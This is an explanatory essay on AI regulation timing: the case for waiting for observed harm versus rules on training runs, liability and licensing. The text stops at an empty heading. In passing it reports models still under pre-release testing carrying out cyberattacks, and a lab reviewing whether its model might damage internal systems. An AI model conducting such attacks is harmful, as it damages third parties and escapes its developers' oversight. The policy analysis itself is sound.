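# Should AI regulation wait for observed harm? The case for waiting and the case for regulating training runs

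## What does it mean to wait for harm, and what is a training run?

AI regulation means the laws and official rules that govern how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Much of the dispute about it concerns timing. Some economists, officials and technologists want governments to wait until AI has done real harm. Others think some harms would come too fast, or be too large, for waiting to work, so they want rules on training runs, the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities.

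On 3 May 2023, Microsoft's chief economist, Michael Schwarz, spoke on a panel about generative AI at the World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* in Geneva. He said governments clearly had to regulate AI, but not "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening". When the moderator, CNN anchor Zain Asher, asked whether he really meant waiting for harm first, he said he did, because nobody could predict where the problems would be. According to The Sociable's *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’*, he then said that driving licences were introduced after dozens of people had died in accidents, and that requiring them when there were two cars on the road would have been a big mistake. He also said that if nobody has lost even a thousand dollars, there is nothing to regulate yet.

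Schwarz was confident that AI would do real damage in the wrong hands, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) led with that warning. Harm alone would not be enough for him to support a rule, since he also wanted any rule to bring society more benefit than cost, as Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft's chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be 'used by bad actors'*. Someone can accept that cost-benefit test and still reject the demand for observed harm, because the test can also count forecast harm.

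It also matters which harm has occurred. A thousand dollars is a low threshold, and a single AI-assisted fraud would meet it. But lawmakers would learn very little from that fraud about how to regulate models that might help someone make a pathogen.

### Two ways to sort the rules

Ex ante regulation applies before harm occurs, through duties such as testing, reporting or holding a licence. Ex post regulation responds to harm through liability, enforcement or new rules. The driving licence is an ex ante duty for new drivers, who need one before they have harmed anyone, but according to Schwarz, lawmakers adopted it only after people had died. People can therefore misunderstand each other when they say "wait for harm". Some may want courts to deal with AI through liability alone, while others may want ordinary ex ante rules at a later date.

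Rules also differ in what they cover. Use-based regulation, such as a law on automated hiring, covers what people do with AI, whichever model they use. Model-based regulation covers the making or release of a model, however it is later used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the usual arguments that use-based rules leave developers free to experiment, and that model-based rules put the paperwork on developers and leave users free.

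One bill can mix these types. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, was model-based. It relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Its compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, was 10^26 FLOP. Developers above the threshold would have had to submit safety plans, an ex ante duty. The bill also had an ex post part, under which the attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose lack of reasonable care led to mass casualties or to losses above $500 million.

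### The life of one model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives enough dates to follow the model from training to release. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Some writers instead use "frontier" for any model above a fixed level of risk. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, point out that this definition would eventually include models far behind the most capable ones.

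A company starts developing a model by deciding how large it will be, setting a budget, gathering data and securing chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, notes that firms use up a model's research compute several months before releasing it. At the planning stage there is no model to test, so a regulator can judge only the plan.

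Pretraining comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio and, for text, predicts what comes next. When it is wrong, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The largest run in one Epoch AI overview, which trained Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, five times the SB 1047 threshold.

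Runs have also been getting longer. In data on 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that a run stops making economic sense at around nine months, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. If that is right, an inspector would have at most about nine months to examine a run in progress.

Pretraining yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers turn it into one by training it further on chosen examples and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as working code. Pretraining and post-training are both part of the training run. Post-training used to take about 1 percent of the compute budget. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry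 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent and expected the share to rise.

Testing overlaps with all of this. Anthropic took snapshots of Mythos Preview at various points in training and examined a version without safeguards, which shows what the model can do when it hasn't been trained to refuse. Outside groups, including government bodies, ran their own tests.

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. This worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Internal deployment, or use within the company, began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and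 web browsers without human help. On 7 April the company announced its decision to give the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work and not to release it generally.

Those two dates are six weeks apart, and a rule that starts at release would not have covered that period. The gap matters in practice. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes cyberattacks that summer by models that companies were still testing before release.

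Deployment generally means making a trained model available to users. Companies can limit access to partners, sell access to everyone through their own servers, or change the safeguards for different customers. Anthropic (2026) describes its later products Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model, so a rule on training would count them once, though a rule on products might well treat them separately. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can also withdraw a model after release. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both products in June 2026 under pressure from the US government.

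Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. Anyone can run it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than a closed model's. The abilities of closed models can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot directly advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the closed ones in cyber ability. After a closed model first shows a given cyber ability, a government would therefore have roughly that long before a comparable model is free to download.

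The table marks where rules could apply along the way. They are possibilities, and most countries have enacted few of them.

| Stage | What a regulator could examine | Rules that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Size, cost and purpose of the run | Registration; a licence to train; identity checks on large customers of data centres |
| Pretraining | Compute used so far; early snapshots | Notice on crossing a compute threshold; protection of the weights against theft |
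| Post-training | Abilities that change from week to week | Repeat tests at set intervals |
| Testing | Test results, with and without safeguards | Compulsory tests; outside audits |
| Internal deployment | The model's behaviour inside the company | Review before staff use it; incident reports |
| Release | The finished product and its safeguards | Approval before sale; limits on who gets access; use-based rules; liability |
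| Copying | Very little, once the weights are public | Limits on publishing weights; prosecution of misuse |

### What could trigger a rule

The stages settle where a rule could apply. They leave open what evidence should persuade a government to write one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers some vocabulary. In OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an "AI incident" is an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. For the argument about waiting, that division is too coarse, because a good deal of the disagreement falls inside "hazard". Four triggers are worth keeping apart:

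1. **Theoretical prediction.** Someone argues, from how AI systems work or from a model of how an attack would go, that harm is likely. No existing system need be able to cause it.
2. **A dangerous ability shown in a test.** Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software is an example. A test of this kind establishes what a model can do, and leaves open whether anyone will use it that way. It also leaves open the marginal risk, which is the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it.
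3. **An incident without serious damage.** A system does something dangerous outside a controlled test, and through luck or a quick response little is lost. Everyday English calls this an incident, though in the OECD's terms it may be only a hazard.
4. **Realised harm.** This is Schwarz's trigger, and it needs a size. He spoke of a thousand dollars. SB 1047 kept the term "critical harm" for mass casualties or losses half a million times larger than that.

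Further down the list, the evidence is stronger, but there is usually less time left to prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt useless or damaging rules, and governments that wait for strong evidence may get it too late. How much the dilemma matters depends on irreversibility. A harm or a rule is irreversible if nobody can later undo it at reasonable cost. Publishing dangerous weights is irreversible, and some rules may be nearly irreversible if companies and agencies form around them.

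Events don't have to follow the order of the list. Harm can occur with no test or near miss before it, and most predictions never reach the later steps.

### Between "wait" and "act now"

People who agree on the trigger can still disagree about how strict the first rule should be. The lightest option Toner and Fist considered in 2023 was a registry, in which developers of the largest models would tell the government how much compute they used, how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities, and what security they had. They thought this was ready to enact. The stricter options were compulsory security standards, tests before release and licences to train. They thought these were premature, partly because there was no agreed set of tests to require.

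"Wait" and "act now" are therefore the ends of a range, and one person can consistently take different positions on it for different rules. They might want a registry based on a prediction, compulsory tests once some model has shown a dangerous ability, and licences only after an incident. An if-then rule sets out this kind of sequence in advance by creating a duty that takes effect only when a stated sign of danger appears.

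Microsoft has taken more than one position. Three weeks after Schwarz spoke, its president, Brad Smith, called for a new US agency and for licences covering both advanced models and the data centres that train them (Kahn, 2023, *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*). Smith thought existing law was probably enough for most applications of AI, but not for the general-purpose models underneath them. In July 2026 he told Nolan that such models need assessment before release.

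The main camps, roughly from the lightest first step to the heaviest, are these:

- Schwarz would wait for real harm and then adopt only rules whose benefits exceed their costs.
- Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would by default apply existing laws sector by sector, which is close to what Google proposed in 2023.
- Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, want a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms.
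- Toner and Fist would begin by giving the government a view of what the leading developers are building.
- Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies at the frontier as companies, with annual spending on research or compute as a possible trigger.
- MacCarthy and Beier want legal oversight of development and testing, before any release.
- Microsoft in 2023, along with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured licences for the most capable models.
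- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build the next AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.
- The more than 25,000 people who signed an open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in the development of advanced systems, and some proposals since then would prohibit "superintelligence" altogether.

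## Why do some people want to wait until harm is observed?

People who want to wait for harm disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some think the dangers are mostly imaginary, while others think they may be real but that nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. The Adam Smith Institute's *We do rather love this debate over AI and regulation* gives the plainest statement of their shared position, that people should be free to try everything and that only proven harm to others could justify a restriction.

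David Sacks is nearer the first group. He was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sacks told them on X to go ahead and slow down, since they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But he rejected a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and he opposed any approval process that would supersede product liability (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a CBS News interview that month, he said of the fear that AI could harm people, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

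John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, ended a 2024 essay for *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection on AI and democracy, by telling readers to relax because "It's going to be great". But in the same conclusion, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he granted that AI is not perfectly safe and that some of the changes it brings will be for the worse. He is confident mostly because he thinks people can fix problems as they arise.

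These differences affect what would change someone's mind. A test that reveals a dangerous ability gives new information to someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary. It does much less to persuade someone who already accepts the danger but doubts that officials would know what to do about it.

### Nobody can foresee a new technology's effects

Cochrane's essay makes this argument most fully, and Sooran quotes it at length in *Cochrane's Law*. Cochrane writes that nobody has foreseen the social and political consequences of a new technology, from movable type to Twitter. Even with hindsight, historians do not agree on whether the industrial revolution helped or hindered democracy. A rule written today would therefore rest on a guess. He asks whether a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rule book for the Boeing 737 without killing air travel. In his account, societies dealt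 with the dangers of looms, cars and aeroplanes as those dangers appeared, and there "has always been time to learn".

Cochrane also thinks his opponents draw the wrong conclusion from uncertainty. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu had written that disrupting complex social relations has unforeseen consequences, so society should pay more attention to the next wave of disruption. Cochrane accepts the premise but replies that if the consequences are unforeseeable, regulators cannot foresee them either.

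The dispute came back in July 2026 with a four-sentence public letter, "We Must Act Now". Its signatories wrote that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study this and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people, but they named no specific rules. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the letter with more than 200 signatures, 16 of them from Nobel laureates. Two days later it had almost 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), whose reporter attributed the broad agreement to the letter's short, vague text.

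Cochrane replied on X that policymakers were being asked to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". The following week, he said on a Cato Institute podcast that economists normally presume that markets work. He argued that someone who wants a regulation should first document a market failure, meaning a case where free exchange leaves people worse off than they could be. They should then show that the regulation would fix it and consider how regulators might fail. He said the signatories had done none of this.

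Cochrane's test is fair, but an advocate of early rules can try to meet it without waiting for harm. If a lab releases a model that helps criminals shut down hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss, so the lab has too little reason to prevent it, even before the first attack. Amodei has pointed to another possible incentive problem, a race to the bottom in which commercial pressure makes serious harms worse. But such problems satisfy only Cochrane's first requirement. They don't show that any particular rule would help, and his objection is stronger there.

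Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the ignorance argument more directly in their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggest that the chief task of early regulation may be to reduce uncertainty by letting officials and the public see how large the risks are. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, have a similar idea called "radical optionality", in which governments keep their options open while they remain unsure. If nobody knows what AI will do, that is a reason to collect information, and a few companies hold some of it. Cochrane replied to a version of this argument on the podcast by saying that economists were already writing an enormous number of papers about AI. But outside economists cannot see the test results of an unreleased model.

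The ignorance argument also looks weaker against some rules than others. In Noahpinion's *How I would regulate AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith agrees with Cochrane about the basic difficulty, and thinks it fairly likely that regulation would slow AI down and still miss the harms that actually come. Yet he approved of the Biden administration's mandate for safety tests on the largest models because it was light. A commenter under a forum post, *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, agreed that governments would regulate AI badly and for that reason preferred an international pause, which is much blunter than Cochrane would like but requires less technical competence than detailed rules.

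I think his argument depends most on his remaining claim, that there has always been time to learn.

 

Anton Korinek, an organiser of the letter who is on leave at Anthropic, disputes this. He argues that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

The evidence on jobs, the only risk named in the letter, supports Cochrane's view so far. He pointed to US unemployment of 4.1 percent and said governments could react to job losses if they came. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, although the employment gap among young workers that it attributes to AI had widened to 19 percent. Job losses tend to build up over months and appear in official statistics, so a government that waits can still respond while they grow.

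One of Cochrane's examples suggests that other harms are different. He complains that people who ask only about the dangers of AI lose sight of larger ones, such as war and pandemics. He writes that an engineered virus almost certainly caused the Covid pandemic, and that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, needed regulating. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from. But if Cochrane is right, the first observed harm was a pandemic, and a useful rule would have had to cover work inside the laboratory.

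### Delay has costs that nobody sees

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". Suppose AI leads to a drug that saves 12,000 people a year. If a rule delays the drug by a month, 1,000 people die whom nobody can name, whereas the victims of an AI accident would be on the news. By this reasoning, officials who fear blame will tend to be too cautious, and a benefit that never arrives leaves no evidence that they were wrong. Cochrane adds examples of fear that he thinks badly harmed whole societies, including the Chinese emperors' ban on ocean voyages in 1430, Europe's resistance to modified crops and the decline of nuclear power.

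Delays also cost companies money. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, notes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that labs recoup much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Cochrane puts a model's half-life at about six months. If its earnings fall at that rate, and rivals aren't delayed, a one-month delay costs the developer about 11 percent of everything the model would ever earn. If a rule delays every leading lab by a month, each loses much less, because competing models also arrive a month later.

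In *The red flag (not that one)*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2026), replies to Andreessen with the history of British roads. Britain abolished its speed limits for cars in 1931, and in 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. In 1935 the government introduced and enforced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, and deaths fell by more than 10 percent within a year. Slower cars saved lives, so Andreessen's claim about "any deceleration" is too strong. A supporter of waiting could answer that the 1935 limit was itself a response to observed harm. That is true, but the thousands of deaths in 1934 were part of the harm done while the government waited.

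Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) objected in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but their success doesn't show how much better they would have done without the regulation.

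The length of the delay depends on what the rule requires. A duty to report a training run delays nothing by itself. A test that runs while the company is still doing its own testing may add a few days. Requiring a licence to train could hold back a model for as long as the agency takes to decide, and Andreessen's argument applies fully to that kind of rule.

### Incumbents shape the rules

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to turn the rules to its own advantage. Cochrane takes the idea from the economists George Stigler and James Buchanan. Established firms give officials political support and later give them jobs, in return for protection from new competitors. He cites the American deregulation of telephones, airlines and trucking in the 1970s. He says it did not bring the predicted harm to consumers and safety, and that the earlier regulations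 had in fact damaged competition.

He thinks large AI companies are already using safety fears against start-ups and open-source developers. They have a motive, because a company that has put $100 billion into a model with a short life and no profits does not want someone else to build on the idea cheaply. SiliconANGLE (2026) counted nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees among the signatories of the July letter. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the labs' call to slow down may be sincere but adds that it would also help them strategically.

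The best evidence is in the detail of what companies ask for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a close reading of a framework OpenAI proposed, found that OpenAI had spelled out preemption, under which federal law would override the states' own AI laws, far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. The part that would relieve the company of other rules was closest to complete. This is evidence of what OpenAI wants, but it does not establish that legislators would agree to it.

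Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares this distrust but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He therefore wants real regulation, since nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared bank supervision to independent monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

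Some incumbents don't want rules. Quiggin describes Meta as consistently resisting effective controls. A company's support for a rule, or its opposition, is a reason to read the rule's text closely.

Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to some rules than to others, depending on who has to comply. A general licensing requirement favours firms that can afford lawyers and withstand long delays. A duty to report training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more would not apply to a start-up training much smaller models, though it could affect a new competitor with enough money to challenge the leading firms.

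### A power to approve is a power to censor

Chatbots pass on knowledge, and Cochrane regards them as a means of communication. If a company must submit a model to an official before release, he expects the official to begin by asking it who won the 2020 US election, or what happened at Tiananmen Square. Even if the official bans nothing, a company that needs an agency's permission to sell its main product has good reason to guess which answers the agency would like. Cochrane cites *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies during the Covid pandemic, as an example of officials using the threat of regulation in this way. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it never decided whether the pressure was unlawful.

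A narrower power would reduce the danger. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. An examiner testing whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't need to ask it about elections. If the law lists the dangers and the tests, a company can go to court when an official goes beyond them. But court cases take months, and a model loses much of its value in that time, so a company might still prefer to please the agency.

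Both sides can cite events in 2026. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that a testing programme which the government called voluntary had become a compulsory licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of American politics, makes a similar criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which is about a framework that officials reportedly completed in August but would not publish. These are the unaccountable powers that Cochrane warned about, but they arose without a licensing law. If a government will intervene anyway once it is frightened, companies have fewer protections without a statute.

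### Rules outlive their reasons

A law is hard to repeal because repeal needs a majority, and by then some people depend on the law. Cochrane's example is copyright, whose long terms he attributes to the protection of Mickey Mouse. Neely (2026) argues in *AI regulation*, a consultant's short note on the history of encryption controls, that lawmakers who act before anyone agrees on what can go wrong tend to lock in the wrong fix.

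AI makes this worse because it changes so fast. Ball thought in June 2026 that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. On the Cato podcast, host Ryan Bourne recalled how much effort economists and lawyers had put into plans to regulate social media platforms like utilities five or six years earlier, before AI disrupted the whole sector.

The usual example is Britain's "red flag" law, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with this law. But according to Quiggin, Parliament wrote it for steam traction engines that might scare horses, and dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. Parliament repealed the rest in 1896, when England had at most a few dozen cars, partly because their wealthy owners lobbied for repeal. So an obsolete rule did survive for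 a while, but Parliament removed it quickly once it began to obstruct influential people, and AI companies have far more influence than those motorists had.

Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date or let an agency update the technical parts. But a rule that expires can lapse just when it is needed, and an agency free to change the tests has more of the discretion that worries Cochrane. Waiting does not necessarily produce a better rule, either. Legislators who act in the weeks after a disaster know more about it, but they work under pressure and may regulate only what went wrong that time.

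### Rivals abroad will not stop

In June 2026 Sacks told Fox Business that America was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". He thought the country could lose the race if it set up an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves drugs (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Cochrane agrees that Americans can slow the technology only at home. He welcomes the rivalry because it stops governments from switching AI off to protect old ways of doing things.

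Sacks returned to the subject in July, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he said this is what happens while America builds approval gates that China will never use. But Anthropic had proposed its gate only five weeks earlier, so the proposal cannot explain how Kimi K3 came so close to American models. Marcus agrees in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is closing the gap, but he denies that American regulation is the cause. He would rather the two countries cooperate.

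Kimi K3, an open-weight model, is better evidence for the narrower claim that American regulators cannot stop a Chinese lab from publishing one. Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that calls for regulation conflate the use of AI with its development. Governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, and already do. Their usual methods work much less well on the development of ever more capable systems, which happens in several countries at once.

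How much a rule would shorten a lead depends on the rule. If each new model had to wait a month for approval, the delay would equal between a ninth and a sixth of the lead that Sacks described. The developer could keep training its next model during that month, so it might lose less in ability than in sales. A limit on training would reduce the lead directly.

This argument is also hard to use in defense of waiting, because it counts against strict rules in one country whenever they are adopted. China will still be a competitor after the first serious harm. If competition is reason enough to reject an American rule in 2026, it will probably be reason enough after an accident too, unless the accident persuades both governments to act.

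### Existing law already covers most harm

Existing law still applies when people use AI. A person who uses it to steal has committed fraud, and a company whose careless use of it injures someone may have been negligent. Neely thinks computer misuse law covers the case of an AI agent that read material it was not authorized to read, and disclosure duties cover the vendor that kept quiet about it. Sacks relies on product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the damage. From 9 December 2026, the EU's version will treat standalone software as a product and hold makers strictly liable, so victims will not have to prove carelessness.

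Where the law has gaps, people in this camp would usually fill them with use-based rules. The same model can draft a birthday message and recommend a dose of medicine, and the danger comes largely from the second use. A medical regulator already knows what a dangerous dose is, which an AI agency would have to learn. The duties also fall on people who know what they are using the system for. Nobody has to approve a general-purpose model before the public may talk to it, which removes much of the worry about censorship. Use-based rules also address foreign competition, because an American hospital must obey the same rules whether it runs a Chinese model or an American one.

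Lorica also has a practical objection to several of the proposed alternatives, which would pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve the process that produces further improvements. He isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition. He asks whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to tidy up a training program, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best result.

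Some of the organisations best known for opposing regulation do not reject every new rule. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2026) holds that managing the risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot do it alone. This position is compatible with some rules on developers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), at Cato, wanted light-touch legislation that still "addresses core concerns".

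The main reply came from a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (recorded on openparliament.ca), who said that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model and that regulating them one at a time becomes a game of whac-a-mole. The witness accepted rules on applications for most risks, but argued that the more extreme risks come from the model itself, so the rule has to apply to the model.

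Use-based rules handle two kinds of harm poorly. The first is deliberate mass harm. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and someone willing to commit that crime will not be deterred by a rule about how to use a chatbot. Liability gives the developer a reason to take care, but only up to what the company can pay, and compensation comes after people have died. The second is harm during development, when the model has no customers and belongs to no sector. Computer misuse law would still apply if a model under test carried out a cyberattack, but no sector regulator would have been monitoring the model.

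### Which rules do these arguments count against?

If existing law already deals with a harm, even a light new rule for that harm is unnecessary. This is the only one of the seven arguments that, if correct, would defeat every early rule. Cochrane's demand for a documented market failure is almost as general, since it applies to a registry as much as to a licence. The risk that a rule will outlive its purpose also applies to any statute, but an obsolete reporting duty creates some needless paperwork, while an obsolete licensing requirement could keep useful models off the market.

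The other objections get stronger as a rule gives officials more power and imposes longer delays. Waiting would help with some of them but not others, as the last column shows.

| Argument | Against a duty to report | Against approval or a licence | Does waiting for harm weaken the objection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Weak, because reports add knowledge | Strong | Yes, for the kind of harm that occurred |
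| Lost benefits | Weak | Strong if approval is slow | Partly, because officials can aim the rule better |
| Capture | Weak if only the largest developers report | Strong | No |
| Censorship | Weak | Strong if officials have wide discretion | No |
| Outdated rules | Moderate | Strong | Partly |
| Foreign rivals | Weak | Strong if one country acts alone | No, unless rivals respond to the harm too |
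| Existing law | Strong where the law already works | Strong where the law already works | Yes, because harm exposes gaps |

Capture, censorship and foreign rivalry are therefore reasons to keep rules narrow at any time, but they don't explain why regulation should wait until after the first disaster. The case for waiting rests mainly on how little we know now, and on the belief that mistakes can be corrected when they appear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a version of that belief in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject scenarios in which AI suddenly advances, so they see little use in planning now for a world beyond the one they describe. They think people will be better able to prepare for that later world once the one they describe has arrived.

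Waiting for observed harm still requires preparation. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* rewrites the economists' letter, replacing its call to steer AI with a call to build the capabilities for a quick and effective response. A government that intends to wait needs to hire people before harm occurs who can recognise a new harm, trace it to its cause and act on it.

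## When does waiting cost less than acting early?

A government that waits for AI to do harm relies on the threat of lawsuits to keep companies careful in the meantime, so the harm from waiting depends first on how well that threat works. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the standard comparison of lawsuits with safety rules, the economist Steven Shavell named four conditions that decide which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He thought existing law was broadly sensible in leaving typical accidents mainly to liability and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

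### Shavell's conditions applied to AI

A company usually knows more about its product than an official does. This favours liability, which makes the company pay for harm but lets it choose the precautions. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that under liability the state does not have to estimate the expected harm, because injurers pay for whatever harm occurs. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, applies the argument to AI. Courts decide once the facts are known, whereas a detailed rule requires someone to choose the precautions before best practice exists.

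This argument is persuasive for a shop's chatbot that misstates the refund policy. The developer of a model that might help someone make a pathogen also knows more than the state, but it may not know enough about the risks. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that regulators cannot list AI's harms in advance, so scholars should pay more attention to remedies after harm occurs. *Certified Safe* (2024) also starts from this unpredictability, but concludes that liability is unlikely to make developers take full account of risks they cannot foresee. Under either approach, a company will not guard against a harm it has never thought of, but a duty to test at least makes it look for harms.

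The sharpest difference between ordinary and catastrophic harm is whether the company responsible can pay for it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if its assets would not cover the harm it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. A precaution that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would save society an expected $2.5 billion a year and the company only $50 million. If lawsuits are its only concern, the company will not take the precaution. This problem does not arise with a $10 million claim from rejected loan applicants, because the company could pay it in full.

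*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect in environmental cases and describes compulsory insurance as a partial remedy. The insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, so the company pays for the expected loss each year, before any disaster. However, a $5 trillion claim would bankrupt any insurer.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes another remedy in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He rejects the view that lawsuits should only fill gaps until regulation arrives, and would let courts award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning an accident that is small enough to compensate but shows the company was also risking something far larger. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he concedes that this works only if there are near misses. If a catastrophe comes without one, the first lawsuit will also come too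 late to prevent it.

Whether anyone would sue depends less on the size of the harm. A patient who gets a wrong dose from a medical chatbot knows who supplied it, but the victims of an engineered pandemic might never learn that its maker had used an AI model, or which one. Small harms can also fail to reach court. If a faulty system costs each of a million people $5, few of them will sue. Weil adds the cases of election interference, which is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim, foreign developers with no local assets, and governments that are immune from suit.

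Waiting can save administrative costs, because courts spend money on a case only after something has gone wrong, while an approval agency has to examine safe and unsafe products alike. This is a strong argument against licensing every business that puts a chatbot on its website, but a much weaker one against licensing frontier developers, because there are only a few of them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the state can keep track of those firms without greatly expanding its capacity. He would still leave the checking to government-authorised private bodies, and would protect developers who volunteer for these checks from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

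Liability is therefore a tolerable stopgap for most ordinary AI harm, and waiting to regulate does fairly little damage there. For a catastrophe, the only remaining reason to rely on lawsuits is that developers know more about the risk than regulators do, and even developers may not know much. Regulators know too little about the risk to set the right standard. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) takes this weakness into account and finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than choosing one.

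### The value of keeping an option open

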